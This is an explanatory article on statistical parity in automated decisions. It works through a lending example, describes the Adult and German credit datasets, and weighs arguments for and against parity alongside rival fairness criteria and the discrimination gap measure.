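# Statistical parity, the discrimination measure and the trade-off with accuracy

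## Decisions, groups, labels and accuracy

Statistical parity is a criterion for automated yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a university place. A decision rule satisfies it when each group, say women and men, receives the favourable answer at the same rate. Rules that computers derive from past records often don't satisfy it. Researchers call the difference between two groups' rates *discrimination*, using the word for a statistic and not a legal finding. Reducing this difference often means making fewer correct decisions, so computer scientists sometimes judge a rule by a single score, its accuracy minus some multiple of the difference, though choosing the multiple is harder than the simple formula makes it look.

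The rules in question are *binary classifiers*. A binary classifier takes certain facts about a person, the *features*, and returns one of two answers. A lender's classifier might take income and existing debts and return "lend" or "refuse". The *label* is the outcome of interest as somebody eventually recorded it: this borrower repaid, that one did not. The *protected attribute* is the characteristic that defines the groups under comparison, such as sex, race or age. (Many authors say "sensitive attribute" instead.) *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats all of these as random variables, which keeps the definitions short. Write X for the features, Y for the label, Ŷ for the classifier's decision and S for the protected attribute, and let 1 stand for the positive value of Y and Ŷ and 0 for the negative one. Three quantities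 then do most of the work:

- The positive rate of group s is P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s), the share of the group that receives the favourable decision.
- The base rate of group s is P(Y = 1 | S = s), the share of the group whose label is positive.
- The accuracy of the classifier is P(Ŷ = Y), the share of all people for whom decision and label agree.

Changing the decision rule can change the positive rate but not the base rate, which depends on the people and on whoever recorded their outcomes. This assumes that decisions do not influence outcomes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede that the assumption often fails, since a prediction may prompt somebody to act. For example, a college that expects a student to drop out may offer help that leads the student to stay.

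All three definitions refer to a *population*, meaning everyone the rule applies to, with fixed probabilities for every combination of features, group and label. A lender or researcher observes only a *sample*, a finite number of records, and the share they count in it is an estimate of the population quantity. A second sample would give a slightly different estimate.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

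In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Their features sort them into four classes, and everyone within a class has the same probability of repayment.

| Probability of repayment | Group A: applicants | Group A: expected to repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: expected to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 240 | 216 | 80 | 72 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 84 | 80 | 56 |
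| 0.4 | 120 | 48 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 12 | 200 | 20 |
| All | 600 | 360 | 400 | 164 |

The base rates follow from the bottom row: 360/600 = 60% in group A and 164/400 = 41% in group B.

Suppose that the lender cares only about accuracy. Accepting a person who repays with probability p is the right decision with probability p, and refusing that person is right with probability 1 − p. Accepting is therefore the better bet exactly when p exceeds 1/2. *Classification* states this as a general fact: no classifier beats the one that puts its cut-off at 1/2, so long as both kinds of mistake count the same. (A real lender may well lose more on a default than on a missed customer, and would then want a higher cut-off. Accuracy ignores the difference.)

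With the cut-off at 0.5, the lender accepts the two upper classes. In group A, that is 240 + 120 = 360 of 600 people, a positive rate of 60%. In group B, it is 80 + 80 = 160 of 400 people, a positive rate of 40%. The positive rates differ by 20 percentage points.

For the accuracy, count the accepted applicants who repay and the refused applicants who would have defaulted:

- Group A: 216 + 84 + (120 × 0.6) + (120 × 0.9) = 216 + 84 + 72 + 108 = 480 correct out of 600, or 80%.
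- Group B: 72 + 56 + (40 × 0.6) + (200 × 0.9) = 72 + 56 + 24 + 180 = 332 correct out of 400, or 83%.
- Together: 812 correct out of 1,000, an accuracy of 0.812.

Moving the cut-off in either direction lowers accuracy. If the lender also accepts the 160 people at 0.4, it is correct for 40% of them instead of 60%, so it makes 32 fewer correct decisions and accuracy falls to 0.780. If it instead refuses the 200 people at 0.7, it makes 80 fewer correct decisions and accuracy falls to 0.732.

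In group A the positive rate equals the base rate, at 60%, because the lender's two kinds of error happen to be equal in number. Of the 360 people it accepts, 60 can be expected to default, and of the 240 it refuses, 60 would have repaid. Group B has fewer acceptances, but accuracy there is three percentage points higher, largely because half of the group is in the lowest class, where refusal is nearly always correct.

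The figure of 0.812 is the accuracy over the whole population. If the lender drew 1,000 applicants at random from such a population and waited to see who repaid, the proportion of correct decisions would typically be within about a percentage point of 81.2% (the standard error is √(0.812 × 0.188 / 1,000), about 0.012).

### Where real classifiers come from

The invented lender knows the repayment probabilities, but a real lender has to estimate them from past cases. To do this, researchers divide their records into three parts. A learning algorithm fits candidate classifiers to the *training data*. Researchers then use the *validation data* to choose among these candidates, which may differ in method or settings. They use the *test data* only at the end, to calculate the figures they publish. They keep the three parts separate because a classifier can fit chance patterns in its training records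 that will not recur, and because the candidate that does best on one set of records tends to do worse on new ones.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) followed this procedure in *Learning Fair Representations* when they compared classifiers on accuracy and discrimination. Edwards and Storkey (2015) also followed it in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They split about 45,000 records into 35,000 for training and about 5,000 each for validation and testing, and repeated the procedure on five random splits.

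### The Adult and German credit data

The 45,000 records are from the Adult income data. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use these data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) describes the task as predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding and colleagues traced the records to a 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau. The full file has 48,842 people. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that 3,620 of them have missing values and that many researchers drop these, which leaves 45,222. The usual protected attribute is sex.

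An appendix to *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) gives the counts by sex and income for the 45,222 records. It labels the sexes only as 0 and 1, but men make up two thirds of the data, so the larger group must be the men.

| | $50,000 or less | Above $50,000 | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20,988 | 9,539 | 30,527 | 31.2% |
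| Women | 13,026 | 1,669 | 14,695 | 11.4% |
| All | 34,014 | 11,208 | 45,222 | 24.8% |

Of the 45,222 people, 34,014 (75.2%) earn $50,000 or less. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a page of notes on the data, gives the same share, 75.22%. A constant rule, which gives everybody the same answer, can therefore be right about three times out of four by predicting "not above $50,000" for each person. Its positive rate is zero for both sexes, so it satisfies statistical parity perfectly even though it is useless. Constant rules are much less accurate in the lending example, where refusing everyone is right for 47.6% of applicants and accepting everyone is right for 52.4%.

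Accuracies on Adult are therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline of 75%. The Toronto notes list sixteen early learning algorithms with error rates between 14.05% and 21.42%, so the best was about 86% accurate. Ding and colleagues obtained 85% with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. All these results are within about eleven points of the baseline. Accuracy within a group also has to be compared with that group's baseline. Ding and colleagues' classifier was right for 92.7% of the women, but the table shows that "no" is the correct answer for 88.6% of them.

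The peculiarity comes from the $50,000 threshold, which was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994 and the 89th percentile among women; the median income was $26,000. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with the actual incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. Both accuracy and the difference in positive rates changed a good deal, and achieving parity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult therefore depend partly on the choice of threshold. The task is also contrived, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, since it is hard to see who would need to predict a person's income from such a file. Nobody in the data gains or loses anything from the prediction, and calling it a "favourable decision" is a convention. Ding and colleagues offer newer census data as a replacement. In their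 successor to the income task, with 1.66 million people surveyed in 2018, the constant rule is right for 63.1% and logistic regression for 77.1%.

The German credit data are closer to the lending example but much smaller: 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, 700 of them good credits and 300 bad. Fabris and colleagues explain two limits on what can be concluded from the sample. It contains only people to whom the bank granted a loan, and its compilers oversampled bad credits, so the 30% does not estimate how often the bank's customers defaulted. They also warn that many papers have wrongly relied on the original documentation, which appears to give each borrower's sex. One of its codes covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, so the sex of those borrowers cannot be recovered. Age is a safer choice of protected attribute,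 and Zemel and colleagues used it. Le Quy and colleagues count 190 borrowers aged 25 or younger, of whom 57.9% were good credits, against 72.8% of the older ones.

These files are small and old, but researchers still use them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a work on the reliability of machine learning, treats Adult and a corrected version of the German data as two of the field's three de facto benchmarks, while acknowledging their problems. The third, COMPAS, concerns criminal defendants in Florida.

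### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

An obvious remedy for unequal positive rates is to leave the protected attribute out of the classifier's inputs. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning. The approach is attractive because anyone can verify compliance by reading the list of features.

The invented lender already complies, because its rule compares a repayment probability with 0.5 and does not use the group. If the probabilities come from income and debts alone, deleting the group column changes no decision, and the positive rates remain 60% and 40%. The rates differ because the features that predict repayment are distributed differently in the two groups. Half of group B falls in the lowest class, compared with a fifth of group A.

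Features can also stand in for the attribute itself, in which case they are called *proxies*. The standard example is the postal code in a country where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. The "relationship" feature in the Adult dataset is a more direct proxy for sex, because its values include "Husband" and "Wife". Removing the sex column but keeping this one hides very little about the sex of people with those entries.

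A proxy can also be less conspicuous and combine several features. *Classification* points out that many features, each only slightly related to the protected attribute, can together identify it with high accuracy. Suppose two groups are of equal size and each feature is normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and group means 0.2 apart. The best guess at a person's group from one such feature is right 54% of the time. If the features are independent, the distance between the group means, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of features, and the best guess from 100 of them is right 84% of the time. A learning algorithm that gains accuracy from the protected attribute will then recover much the same gain from these features, even if no one intends it to.

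*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* provides some evidence that this happens in practice. In one experiment, a neural network predicts income on Adult with the gender column removed from the input. The network reduces each person to 64 numbers and predicts income from them. A second classifier recovered gender from these numbers for 74% of people, compared with about 67.5% for guessing "man" every time. The leak is modest, but the network was trained only to predict income.

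Another option is to delete the proxies too. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes an attempt on the Adult dataset, with marital status as the protected attribute. Relationship status was little more than a finer version of marital status, and removing it and retraining lowered the association. But there was also a proxy that combined three other features, and deleting all three could damage the predictions. Le Quy and colleagues note more generally that removing everything that correlates with the protected attribute may leave data of little use for the task.

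Deleting the attribute from the lender's files also makes it harder to check for disparities between groups. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, consider a bank that wants to compare its acceptance rates for Black and white applicants. The check is trivial if the bank knows each applicant's race, but many firms don't, because the law forbids them to ask or because they prefer to hold as little sensitive data as possible. They must then estimate group membership from the same proxies that make the check necessary.

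## What statistical parity requires, and the arguments for and against it

Deleting the protected attribute leaves the lender's positive rates at 60% and 40%, so anyone who wants equal rates has to require them outright. Statistical parity is that requirement:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The most common other name for statistical parity is "demographic parity", and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking". Many authors prefer to define it as *independence*, meaning that the decision Ŷ and the protected attribute S are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help guess the other.

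*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) points out that the two definitions agree when there are only two possible decisions. Suppose that every group has the same positive rate r. The positive rate of the whole population is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size, so it is also r. Knowing a person's group therefore changes neither the probability of acceptance, r, nor the probability of refusal, 1 − r, so the decision is independent of the group. Conversely, if the decision is independent of the group, each group's positive rate equals the population's, so all groups have the same rate.

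Under parity, the decision carries no information about the applicant's group, so the people a lender accepts have the same group composition as the people who applied. Group B makes up 40% of the invented lender's applicants but only 31% of its acceptances (160 of 520). *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the starting point for most of the later debate, credits parity with one clear advantage, which is that the decision cannot pass on what proxies reveal about group membership, however many of them went into it.

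With three or more outcomes, independence is a stronger condition than equal acceptance rates. If a lender refuses 40% of each group, but gives cheap loans to 50% of group A and 10% of group B, and expensive loans to the remaining 10% of A and 50% of B, the groups receive loans at the same rate, yet the decision depends on the group. For scores, a weaker version of independence requires only that the groups have equal average scores, which can still produce unequal acceptance rates. If everyone in one group scores 0.55, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.2, the averages are the same, but a cut-off at 0.5 accepts all of the first group and half of the second.

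### Several groups and approximate parity

When there are more than two groups, all of their positive rates must be equal. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a variant that compares each disadvantaged group with a single privileged one. The variant makes a difference only when the definition allows some tolerance, because groups that exactly match the privileged group also match each other. If the privileged group's rate is 50% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the variant allows two other groups to have rates of 45% and 55%, which are ten points apart.

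People also belong to several groups at once. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, quote an example in which race and sex divide a population into four equal parts, and a classifier accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, so parity holds for both sex and race even though the classifier refuses every Black woman. Researchers call this *fairness gerrymandering*. Requiring parity among all four combinations prevents it. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves that parity among the combinations implies parity for each attribute. The rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for Black women and white women. In practice, however, the combinations are smaller groups, and some may have few records.

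Dwork and colleagues define approximate parity using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. A rule satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the distance between the groups' outcome distributions is at most ε. For the invented lender, the distance is ½(|0.60 − 0.40| + |0.40 − 0.60|) = 0.20, the gap between the positive rates. With two outcomes, ε is therefore a limit on that gap. For the lender with cheap and expensive loans, the distance is ½(0.40 + 0.40 + 0) = 0.40, even though the refusal rates are identical.

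None of these formulas contains the label Y, so a lender can check parity on the day it decides, without waiting to see who repays. This is useful because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Most of the objections to parity also stem from the absence of Y.

### Cases that test the definition

A lottery satisfies parity, as a constant rule does. If the lender gives every applicant a 52% chance of a loan, the positive rate is 52% in both groups, but only about half of the decisions are right (0.52 × 0.524 + 0.48 × 0.476 = 0.501). A lottery is not obviously unjust, and schools sometimes use one to fill places, but it is a poor way for a bank to choose borrowers.

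A lender with perfect foresight, at the other extreme, accepts exactly the people who will repay. Its positive rates equal the base rates, 60% and 41%, so it violates parity by 19 points, almost as much as the ordinary lender. To satisfy parity while still accepting 60% of group A, it would have to lend to 76 people in group B who it knows will default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, regard this as a serious flaw in parity. In their view, a predictor that reproduces the actual outcomes can hardly be discriminatory, so a criterion that forbids it must be measuring something other than discrimination.

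Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that wants to discriminate against a group and deliberately selects unqualified members of that group, so that their poor performance will seem to justify excluding the group later. They also mention a milder version from hiring, in which auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms comply without taking care to invite the best ones. In the lending example, if the lender accepts 60% of group A as before, it must accept 240 people from group B, but parity allows it to choose any 240. If it chooses the most promising applicants, 148 can be expected to repay (62%). The expected number falls to 98 (41%) if it chooses at random and to 36 (15%) if it chooses the least promising.

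This can happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues note that a classifier may select well in one group and badly in another because it had few training records for the second. But a competent lender that wants accuracy has no reason to choose badly. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) reviews earlier theorems showing that the best rule under parity takes the people most likely to succeed from each group. The objection therefore works well against treating parity as sufficient for fairness, but less well against using it together with some measure of performance.

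The lender can also achieve parity by levelling down. If it refuses the 120 applicants in group A with a 0.7 probability of repayment, its positive rate for that group falls to 40% and parity holds, but nobody in group B is better off. Parity also measures only how often decisions are favourable, so two groups with equal rates may still receive offers of different value. *Algorithmic Fairness* mentions the "glass cliff", the tendency of organisations to appoint women to leading positions when the risk of failure is high. Comparing appointment rates would not detect this tendency.

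### Four alternatives

Unlike statistical parity, most of the rival criteria use the label. The table applies them to the invented lender's original rule, which accepts everyone whose repayment probability exceeds 0.5.

| Criterion | What it requires | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal positive rates | 60% | 40% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal acceptance rates among people who would repay | 83% | 78% |
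| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, plus equal acceptance rates among people who would default | 83% and 25% | 78% and 14% |
| Predictive parity | Equal repayment rates among the people accepted | 83% | 80% |
| Individual fairness | Similar decisions for similar people | Depends on the measure of similarity | Depends on the measure of similarity |

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds as replacements for parity. Perfect predictions satisfy both, so improving the predictions no longer conflicts with meeting the criterion. Equal opportunity also has a loophole. The lender could keep its careful rule for group A and accept 83% of group B by lottery. People who would repay would then have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, even though the lender had not assessed anyone in group B. Equalised odds closes this loophole because it also requires equal acceptance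 rates among defaulters, and the lottery would accept 83% of group B's defaulters, against 25% of group A's.

Parity and equalised odds can hold together only in special circumstances. A group's positive rate is made up of the repayers and the defaulters whom the lender accepts. Write T for the acceptance rate among repayers, F for the rate among defaulters and b for the base rate. Then

positive rate = T × b + F × (1 − b).

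If T and F are the same in both groups, the positive rates differ by (T − F) × (0.60 − 0.41). With these base rates, the difference is zero only if T = F, which means the lender distinguishes repayers from defaulters no better than chance. If T and F differ, the positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal.

*Sufficiency*, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines as independence of label and group given the prediction, extends predictive parity to the people the lender refuses. It conflicts with statistical parity for much the same reason. If two groups have equal positive rates, equal repayment rates among the accepted and equal repayment rates among the refused, their base rates must be equal too. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) calls the broader result the impossibility theorem.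 Except in highly constrained cases, a rule can satisfy only one of independence, separation (the general form of equalised odds) and sufficiency. Unlike statistical parity, predictive parity may also lead the best rule to prefer people who are *less* likely to succeed, according to the theorems that Wilms and Heitz review, because a lender can equalise repayment rates by passing over the best applicants in one group.

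Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues offer in place of parity, compares pairs of people rather than groups. Someone must supply a distance between any two people, from 0 to 1, that measures how different they are for the decision being made. The rule gives each person a probability of acceptance, and two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their repayment probabilities. The lender's cut-off then fails, because applicants at 0.7 and 0.4 are only 0.3 apart, yet the first always gets a loan and the second never does. A lender that accepted each applicant with a probability equal to their repayment probability would pass, with positive rates of 60% and 41% for the two groups.

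Dwork and colleagues also prove that the largest gap individual fairness allows equals the *earthmover distance* between the groups. This is the smallest average distance the members of one group must be moved to make its distribution match the other's. In the lending example it is 0.19, so the last rule's 19-point gap is the largest allowed. If the groups were alike, individual fairness would produce parity by itself. But individual fairness requires a measure of distance between individuals. Hardt and colleagues doubt that anyone can usually supply a suitable one, and Dwork and colleagues themselves call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

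### The objection from qualification

The case of perfect foresight reflects a more general objection to parity. A recent version, in *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026), is that enforcing independence can give groups with different levels of "merit" the same expected outcome. The argument, with its premises, is as follows.

1. Decisions should track qualification. Equally qualified people should have the same chance of the favourable decision, and better-qualified people should have at least as good a chance as others.
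2. The share of qualified people differs between the groups.
3. Therefore, a rule that satisfies parity either treats some equally qualified people differently or disregards qualification altogether.

The argument is valid if people are simply qualified or unqualified, by the formula already used for equalised odds. It also holds for the lender's four classes. Let q₉, q₇, q₄ and q₁ be the chances of acceptance for applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and suppose that the lender uses the same four chances for both groups. From the shares of each group in each class, the positive rate in group A exceeds that in group B by

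0.2q₉ + 0.1q₄ − 0.3q₁ = 0.2(q₉ − q₁) + 0.1(q₄ − q₁).

By premise 1, neither bracket can be negative, so the gap is zero only if q₉, q₄ and q₁ are equal. Since q₇ lies between q₉ and q₄, it must then equal them too. This means the lender gives everyone the same chance, as in a lottery.

To avoid the lottery, the lender must treat the groups differently. It might accept the most promising 240 people in group B, including all 40 with a repayment probability of 0.4, while still refusing the 120 people in group A with the same probability. A defender of parity must answer the complaint of those 120 people.

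A thought experiment in the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* strengthens their case. Each person holds a coin with a known probability of landing heads, and a predictor reads that probability off the coin. It uses only the relevant information, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. Yet if the coins most likely to land heads are concentrated in one group, the predictor violates most of the statistical criteria. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics of Hedden accept that these criteria are not necessary for fairness in every system, but argue that they remain relevant to most systems now in use and may be necessary for some. The invented lender resembles Hedden's predictor because it knows the true probabilities. Defences of parity often start from the fact that real lenders do not know them.

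### Are the groups really different?

Premise 2 is about qualification, but a lender has only a measurement of it. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish the two by describing how people are born with potential, their lives turn it into abilities, and someone then measures those abilities, often imperfectly. A difference between groups can arise at either step. In an example they take from the researcher Reuben Binns, women appear to repay loans less often than men. If lenders have been more lenient with men who paid late, the records exaggerate the difference, which Hertweck and colleagues call *measurement bias*. If more women than men are single parents and this makes repayment harder for them, the records are correct and the difference comes from people's circumstances, which they call *life's bias*.

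Measurement bias can be severe. Foulds and Pan describe a London medical school that developed a program for screening applicants around 1980. Its designers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's, and like the panel, it gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview. The "label" in this case was the panel's opinion. When such labels are the only evidence that one group is less qualified, premise 2 has little support.

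But this reply justifies parity only if measurement bias explains the entire difference. Suppose that leniency towards group A explains nine of the nineteen points between the lender's base rates. Equal positive rates would then overcorrect, because the other ten points would remain without the leniency. Hertweck and colleagues derive the same condition from an earlier framework by Friedler and others: parity is sure to avoid discrimination only if the measurements are biased *and* the groups' actual abilities are equal. Anyone who defends parity by pointing to biased labels therefore needs an estimate of the size of the bias. Experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt labels are one way to study the effects of such bias.

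### Should decisions track qualification?

Premise 1 is open to objection if the qualifications result from injustice. Foulds and Pan quote a summary of a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, which describes a hundred-yard dash in which one runner's legs are shackled. That runner has gone ten yards when the other has gone fifty. If the judges then remove the shackles and let the race continue, the runner is still forty yards behind. On this view, the 120 refused applicants in group A owe part of their relative position to a head start, and treating them exactly like their counterparts in group B would preserve that advantage.

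Hertweck and colleagues develop this into a rule that parity is right if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. The rule includes life's bias because people are no more responsible for the circumstances in which they grew up than for errors in how others measure them. If such errors are a reason for correcting a decision, those circumstances seem to be one as well. The rule is limited to unjust life's bias because not every influence of circumstances is unjust. Luck egalitarians, who object to all inequalities for which people are not responsible, disagree about which influences are unjust with followers of John Rawls, who accept some inequalities of talent if they benefit the worst off.

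Hertweck and colleagues then refute their own rule with two invented cases. In the first, two groups are equally prone to a severe congenital disease, but poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. A prenatal therapy cures the disease but leaves the child with monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The group that suffers the injustice receives the therapy more often, which violates parity. Equalising the rates would benefit nobody, because it would mean withholding the cure from somebody who needs it or giving migraines to somebody who doesn't.

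In the second case, drones search for people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, where each flight saves fewer people. If the operators maximise the number of lives saved, the city group is perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued. No injustice led people to live where they do, yet there seems to be a strong reason to make their chances of rescue more equal. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this case is less decisive than the first, because the operators should also care about how many people they save in total.

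The first case seems to refute the rule, and the two cases together suggest what it leaves out. In the flood, everyone needs rescue equally, so premise 2 is false there, and the groups differ only in how much it takes to help them. In the medical case, the need itself differs, and a "favourable" decision harms anyone who is healthy.

Wilms and Heitz, following earlier work by Baumann and others, express the difference with a table that gives a value for each combination of decision and outcome. Comparing positive rates is the same as comparing average benefits if a favourable decision is worth 1 to everybody, whatever the outcome, and an unfavourable one is worth 0. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that parity within subgroups likewise coincides with equality of benefit if the value of a decision depends on neither the outcome nor the person's group.

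Loans may not meet this condition, since a default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have. Suppose a loan is worth +1 to a person who repays and −1 to a person who defaults. Under the original rule, group B has 128 repayers and 32 defaulters among its 400 members, an average benefit of 0.24. If the lender achieves parity by accepting the group's 240 most promising members, there are 148 repayers and 92 defaulters, and the average falls to 0.14, so the policy meant to help group B harms it. If a default is worth −0.2, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.32. The head-start argument is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how loans affect the people who receive them. A scholarship or a training place fits Johnson's metaphor better than a loan, because it may improve a person's prospects even if their results are disappointing.

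Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a definition of fairness, but they offer a way of imposing it for such purposes, which they call fair affirmative action. They still require similar decisions for similar people within each group, but relax this requirement between groups. They match members of one group to members of the other so that the total distance between matched people is as small as possible. They note that one philosophy of affirmative action would treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group, since unequal access to resources may have kept the disadvantaged group from developing some of its potential. The method guards against a firm that deliberately picks the wrong people. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) observes that most authors cite Dwork and colleagues only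 for individual fairness, though their method also aims at group fairness.

### Parity within relevant strata

A third reply is to accept both premises and weaken the criterion. *Conditional statistical parity* requires equal positive rates only among people who are alike in certain legitimate respects. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives the example of 20 men and 10 women applying for a job, where 10 of the men and 6 of the women are young. If the employer treats age as a legitimate factor and hires five of the young men, it should hire three of the young women. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) instead requires that, within each group of similar people, Black people make up the same share of those who gain an advantage as of those who don't, and proves that this is equivalent to requiring equal rates.

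The best-known example used to argue for conditioning is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women, but as Foulds and Pan recount, more than half of the departments admitted women at the higher rate. Women had applied more often to selective departments. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants of each sex and another admits 20%. If 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 52 men and 28 women, although neither department treats the sexes differently. Forcing the totals to be equal would require the departments to admit men and women at different rates.

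Conditional parity answers the objection only to the extent that the strata capture qualification. If the invented lender conditions on the repayment probability, its original rule satisfies conditional parity because it treats everyone in a class alike, but the 20-point gap remains. Conditioning on the actual label instead gives equalised odds, and conditioning on nothing gives plain parity. The dispute is then about which factors are legitimate, and the earlier arguments about causes apply again. Women at Berkeley may have chosen their departments freely, or schools and colleges may have steered them towards those departments. Foulds and Pan argue more generally that systemic bias is itself a confounding variable, and that a causal analysis that omits it will not give correct answers either.

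### Equality as an aim, and decisions under uncertainty

Some arguments for parity do not depend on why groups differ. Foulds and Pan consider equality valuable in itself, and ask whether a parent with one toy and two similarly behaved children should give it to the slightly better behaved child or have them share it. The analogy is imperfect, because children can take turns with a toy, whereas a lender that equalises rates still refuses many people outright. Foulds and Pan also cite the benefits of diversity in organisations. Their most persuasive example comes from their own research on a career-advice system, which tended to recommend computer science to boys and nursing to girls. Neither recommendation rewards merit, so the objection based on qualifications does not apply, and reducing the difference between boys and girls made the advice less stereotyped.

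Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments made by Dwork, Hardt and their colleagues and found the case against parity "rather weak". That seems right if the case is meant to rule out parity in every application. The examples of the lottery and the badly chosen interviewees show only that parity does not guarantee fairness, and neither does equal opportunity. The objection from qualification is more serious, but it depends on premises that hold only in some applications.

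Often nobody knows whether they hold. Foulds and Pan propose a default for such situations. Removing a legitimate difference harms the advantaged group, while leaving an unjust one in place harms the disadvantaged group, which is usually less able to bear it. They conclude that if the difference is at least as likely to be unjust as legitimate, intervening does less expected harm, provided that it reduces accuracy only slightly and no other intervention suits the case better. This conclusion depends on a favourable decision benefiting the people who receive it. If failing to repay a loan harms a borrower as much as repaying one benefits them, a lender that wrongly imposes parity by accepting more applicants from group B places a large part of the harm on group B.

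## The discrimination measure

Real classifiers almost never give two groups exactly the same positive rate, so pursuing parity requires a measure of how far a classifier is from it. The usual measure is the difference between the two rates, which machine-learning researchers adopted around 2010. *Classifying without discriminating* (Kamiran and Calders, 2009) sets out the problem of learning an unbiased classifier from biased records. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) modifies naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, to make its predictions independent of a protected attribute. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011), an extended version of the 2009 work, defines discrimination as the positive rate of the favoured group minus that of the "deprived" group.

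Later authors kept the name but changed the formula. Zemel and colleagues dropped the sign and averaged predictions between 0 and 1. Edwards and Storkey also dropped the sign, but they counted yes/no decisions. For groups A and B, their version is

gap = | (Σ_A ŷᵢ) / N_A − (Σ_B ŷᵢ) / N_B |

Here ŷᵢ is 1 if person i receives the favourable decision and 0 otherwise. Σ_A adds these values over group A, which gives the number of acceptances, and N_A is the group's size. Σ_B and N_B are defined the same way for group B, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign. The invented lender accepts 360 of 600 people in group A and 160 of 400 in group B, so its gap is |360/600 − 160/400| = |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20.

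The gap ranges from 0 (parity) to 1 (the lender accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other). The two groups' acceptance rates count equally, whatever the groups' sizes, so one more acceptance in group B narrows the lender's gap by 1/400, or 0.25 percentage points, while one more refusal in group A narrows it by 1/600, or 0.17 points.

### Signed and absolute gaps

If the lender subtracts group B's rate from group A's and keeps the sign, its gap is +0.20. A rule that accepted 40% of group A and 60% of group B would have a signed gap of −0.20. The absolute gap is 0.20 in both cases, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. A signed gap does, but only if the reader knows the order of subtraction, which varies between authors. Kamiran and Calders subtract the deprived group's rate from the favoured group's, so a positive number means the deprived group is at a disadvantage. *Size-adaptive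 Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the rate of everyone else from the rate of the group being examined, which would give the lender's group B a gap of −0.20.

The sign of the gap is essential when correcting a classifier. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) describes Calders and Verwer's procedure, which makes repeated small adjustments as long as the signed gap is positive. Each adjustment either raises the protected group's chance of a positive prediction or lowers the other group's, depending on whether the classifier currently makes fewer positive predictions than there are positive labels in the data. If the procedure used the absolute gap instead, an adjustment that overshot zero would look like remaining discrimination, and the procedure would push further in the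 same direction.

Absolute values also prevent opposite gaps from cancelling. Suppose a lender has two branches with signed gaps of +0.10 and −0.10, and each group has the same number of applicants at both branches. The signed gaps average zero, and the lender as a whole satisfies parity, but neither branch does. The absolute gaps average 0.10, which reflects the disparity within the branches.

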